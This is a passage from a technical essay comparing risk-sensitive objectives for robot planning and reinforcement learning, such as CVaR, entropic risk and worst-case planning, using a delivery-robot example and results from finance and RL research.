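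CVaR itself amounts to a penalty of this kind, applied to the minutes above the best policy's VaR. Here that VaR is 6 minutes, and the average excess over it is 2.8 minutes for D and 4.9 for B. With CVaR, though, the designer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance.

Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting penalties by hand can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. But a designer can also adjust a tail objective's $\alpha$ until the robot behaves as desired. With penalties, the designer at least specifies how bad each outcome is and can use ordinary dynamic programming.

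### The expected-utility objection

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, holds that a penalty is the right way to express any attitude to risk. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) summarises von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument that a person whose preferences satisfy five axioms must act as if maximising the average of some utility function. One axiom, *independence*, requires that a person who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble.

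CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a robot can take policy B or a detour that always loses 90 minutes. In the second row of the table, half of the customers cancel before the robot leaves, so the loss for them is 0. In the third row, every delay is half as long.

| Case | CVaR, detour | CVaR, B | Entropic risk, detour | Entropic risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
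| Every order goes ahead | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90.6 |
| Half of the customers cancel | 90 | 50 | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| Every delay is halved | 45 | 50 | 45 | 10.6 |

Here $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\theta$ is 0.01. Cancellations don't affect the orders that go ahead, yet CVaR switches from the detour to B because the worst 5 percent of all orders is now the worst 10 percent of the orders that go ahead. Entropic risk keeps its ranking because cancellations add the same amount to the average of $e^{\theta X}$ for both options. However, halving the delays reverses the entropic risk ranking but not the CVaR ranking.

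No risk-averse utility function avoids both problems. Adding a fixed delay to every run leaves the ranking unchanged only if the utility is linear or exponential. Of these, only the linear utility, which ranks by the average, is also unaffected by rescaling.

CVaR has its own axiomatic justification. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) credit Wang and Zitikis with the first economic axioms that single out CVaR. One of those axioms requires the total risk of certain portfolios to equal the sum of their individual risks. Han and colleagues replace it with an aversion to concentrated risk and show that, together with three standard axioms, CVaR is still the only measure that qualifies. So CVaR isn't arbitrary, but aversion to concentration matters more to a bank regulator than to the owner of one robot.

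Majumdar and Pavone add that people in experiments don't choose as expected utility predicts, and that they dislike not knowing the probabilities. Since this evidence only describes how people choose, a defender of the independence axiom can reply that those choices are mistakes.

In practice, the violation matters most when an agent recalculates its risk partway through a task, because this causes the time inconsistency described earlier. A designer can avoid the cancellation problem by deciding beforehand which runs count. If only orders that go ahead count, the detour scores better at any cancellation rate.

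### Failures missing from the loss

A risk measure can only account for the losses that the designer records. If the designer leaves out a kind of harm, optimizing a tail objective may lead to more of that harm than optimizing the average loss would.

Suppose traffic jams cause the worst 5 percent of a robot's delays. A route along a crowded pavement adds one minute to every trip but avoids ten minutes of delay in a jam. It raises the average loss by half a minute and lowers the CVaR by nine minutes, assuming jams still cause the worst delays. If the loss measures only delay and omits collisions with pedestrians, a robot trained to minimize CVaR will take the pavement, while one trained to minimize average loss won't.

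Changing $\alpha$ can't correct this. The designer has to add collisions to the loss, which requires someone to notice them. Reading the records of a policy's best runs, as well as its worst, can reveal harm that the loss left out.

### Losses pushed past the limit

Someone who works under a risk limit may also move losses into outcomes the limit doesn't cover. At $\alpha = 0.05$, replacing a 6 percent chance of losing 50 with a 4.9 percent chance of losing 500 lowers VaR from 50 to 0 but raises CVaR from 50 to 490.

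Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that an investor needs no intention to deceive for this to happen. Their investor maximises expected utility but must keep wealth above a floor with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The best plan has three parts:

- In good conditions, the investor behaves much as an investor without the limit would.
- In moderately bad conditions, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor.
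- In the worst conditions, which have a total probability of exactly $\alpha$, the investor buys no protection, because it costs most there.

Under a VaR limit, the investor spends money on protection against moderate losses and so ends up poorer in the worst conditions than without the limit. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of the loss instead, which makes losses smaller when they occur. For reasonable parameters, expected losses under the VaR limit could be several times larger.

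The effect on the whole market is less clear. In a follow-up published by the BIS, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that VaR limits tend to reduce volatility, as intended, but in some cases make extreme losses more likely.

Replacing VaR with CVaR doesn't always solve the problem. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, study traders who have little to lose beyond their jobs. Suppose a contract costs nothing, gains 25 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is $(1 \times 100 - 4 \times 25)/5 = 0$. Because CVaR is positively homogeneous, a million copies of the contract also have a CVaR of 0, so a trader could take a 1 percent chance of losing 100 million without using any of their CVaR limit.

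Whether such contracts exist depends on the market and the model. If returns are normally distributed, Armstrong and Brigo find that the contracts could exist at $\alpha = 0.01$ only if returns were unrealistically high for the risk. In the Black–Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices, traders can construct them at every $\alpha$. For options on the S&P 500 share index, CVaR limits failed under some plausible heavy-tailed models, even at very small $\alpha$.

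A limit on expected utility can stop these traders if the utility function penalises large losses more than proportionally. Entropic risk is an example. At $\theta = 0.001$, one of the contracts above has an entropic risk of about −24, and 100 of them together have an entropic risk of about 5,400. This sensitivity to scale was a nuisance with halved delays, but it is useful here.

A delivery robot can't take a million copies of a route, so this argument applies mainly to trading programs and other agents that choose the size of their bets. The traders' limited liability has a closer parallel in machine learning. If a program records every loss above 500 minutes as 500, the agent has no reason to prefer a 500-minute loss to a 5,000-minute one.

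### Chance and ignorance

One operator knows that a yard traps one robot in 100. Another is 90 percent sure that the yard is harmless, but sees a 10 percent chance that it traps one robot in ten. Both face a 1 percent risk on a single run. Over ten trips, failures cluster under the unknown rate, because the yard is either safe on all ten or dangerous on all ten. At $\theta = 0.01$, the entropic risk of the total delay is about 906 minutes with the known rate and 2,526 with the unknown one.

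*Soft-robust* methods give each plausible model a probability and apply a risk measure to that uncertainty. *RASR* does this with entropic risk and EVaR, and also covers the randomness within each model. To make planning practical, it assumes that the true model changes at random at every step. Planning with entropic risk then reduces to planning with the average transition probabilities. The EVaR version uses the same averages because it solves a series of entropic problems. If each trip is one step, the method gives 906 minutes for the yard even when the operator is unsure, because it can't represent a yard that stays dangerous from one trip to the next.

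*Robust* methods drop the probabilities and plan for the worst model in a set. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) look for the highest CVaR over such a set. If no probability can exceed $K$ times its estimated value, they replace the problem with ordinary CVaR at the stricter level $\alpha/K$. If the set instead allows a KL divergence of up to $K$, they use EVaR at the level $\alpha e^{-K/\alpha}$.

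The EVaR version can be very cautious. For policy B at $\alpha = 0.05$, a divergence of 0.01 lets the failure rate rise from 1 percent to about 2.7 percent, which makes the worst CVaR about 270. The EVaR formula gives about 401.

The CVaR version can err in the other direction, because Ni and Lai limit the error at each step, and these errors compound over a run. With $K = 1.05$, a run of 20 steps can be $1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$ times as likely as estimated, so the level should be $\alpha/2.65$, not $\alpha/1.05$.

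They also let $K$ depend on the state and action, which suits a robot whose map is good in some places and poor in others. But when every $K$ is 1, their planning equation becomes Chow and colleagues' equation, so Hau and colleagues' counterexample applies to it too.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* explains why better methods have been hard to find. When a risk measure applies only across models, ordinary dynamic programming requires the measure to be positively homogeneous, which excludes entropic risk, and additive over independent quantities, which excludes CVaR. Among measures that depend only on the distribution and never rank a uniformly worse outcome as better, it works only for the worst case, the best case and, if the model changes at random at every step, the average.

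Even the average does not satisfy the one-step equation when the model is unknown but fixed. Suppose each step of a task earns a reward of 1, each step of delay halves a reward's value, and the task continues after each step with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average total is $2\log 2$, about 1.386. Using that value in the one-step equation, with the average continuation probability of 0.5, gives 1.347. This is too low because the equation leaves out what the agent learns when the task continues, which is that the continuation probability is probably high.

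The result covers only planning over the original states. A planner can still add information to the state, which takes more computation, use nested measures, which make the objective harder to interpret, or follow a gradient, which gives weaker guarantees. When the model is fixed but unknown, finding the best VaR is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast on large problems. How hard the problem is for CVaR and entropic risk is still unknown.

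### What caution costs

Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car built never to crash would never leave the garage. This is partly a problem with the loss function. If it counts only crashes, even a car that minimises the average loss should stay parked. The designer has to add a penalty for not making the journey. A robot whose only route is policy B will stay at home if the penalty for a missed delivery is less than 5 minutes under the average, 100 under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, or 500 under the worst case. A penalty that works for one objective may therefore be far too small for another.

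Caution can also stop an agent from learning that an option is safe. Suppose a new route loses 400 minutes on one run in 1,000 and no time on the others. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 8 minutes, slightly better than policy A's 10. If the robot tries the route 100 times, there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure. One failure raises the estimated CVaR to 80, so the robot returns to A and collects no more data on the route. The estimated average loss would be only 4 minutes, and a robot that minimised the average would keep trying the route.

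Blindness to success makes this worse, because the program may discard the runs in which a better strategy worked. The designer can require more trials in a simulator, but each trial on a street risks a real failure, so giving up a slightly better route may be the right decision there.

Using a risk-averse objective doesn't always slow learning. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that some algorithms designed for objectives other than average return can't find the best policy for those objectives, but sometimes reach a higher average return and learn faster.

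### A guide to choosing

CVaR is often the default for reasons unrelated to the task. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), for example, focuses on it because it is intuitive and common in recent research. In the table, the choice of objective depends on the kind of failure instead.

| Objective | Suits | How to set it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
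| Average with a penalty | Failures whose harm the designer can price | Ask how much routine loss is as bad as one failure | A wrong price gives a wrong policy |
| Limit on failure probability | Failures that either happen or don't, with an agreed acceptable rate | Choose the rate, then check that testing can confirm it | Ignores severity |
| CVaR | Losses that vary in size, with enough runs in the tail | Choose which runs count, then compare several levels | Ignores differences outside the tail |
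| Entropic risk | Long tasks with light tails and fixed units | Ask what certain loss is as bad as a known gamble | Depends on the scale of the losses |
| Worst case | A short list of disturbances that the system must survive | List the disturbances | Ignores how likely each one is |

To set a penalty for getting stuck, the operator can compare policies A and B. A always loses 10 minutes and B gets stuck once in 100 runs, so A is better if one stuck robot is worse than 1,000 minutes of ordinary delay. People who can't judge whether it is may still agree that no more than one robot in 1,000 should get stuck. Confirming that rate takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Majumdar and Pavone also consider limits on the probability of failure suitable for yes-or-no events like collisions, but not for failures that vary in size.

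For CVaR, $\alpha$ should start above the current failure rate. Otherwise, training may get no signal when all failures have the same loss. The designer can lower $\alpha$ later if there are enough tail runs to learn from.

For entropic risk, an operator who considers a guaranteed loss of 10 minutes exactly as bad as policy B should set $\theta$ to about 0.0026. If the robot starts making trips ten times as long, the operator has to make a new comparison of this kind.

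*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) points out that the worst case depends only on the distribution's worst outcome. A robot that gets stuck once in a million runs therefore scores the same as one that gets stuck in half its runs. Majumdar and Pavone accept the worst case for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a planned path, where the possible disturbances are small and well understood.

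*Ergodic Risk Measures* argues that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that must adapt forever. A static measure either needs unlimited memory or eventually stops counting new events, and a nested measure fixes today how the agent will rank future outcomes. The objection to nested measures is less convincing, because an agent that discovers its model was wrong can recalculate the measure with a better model. Still, an operator should revisit the objective whenever the task changes.

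Before training on any of these objectives, an engineer can score a few existing policies under all five. If the rankings agree, the engineer can use the average with a penalty, since it is the easiest to train. If they disagree, the engineer can show the operator the worst runs of the competing policies and ask which failures are easier to accept.
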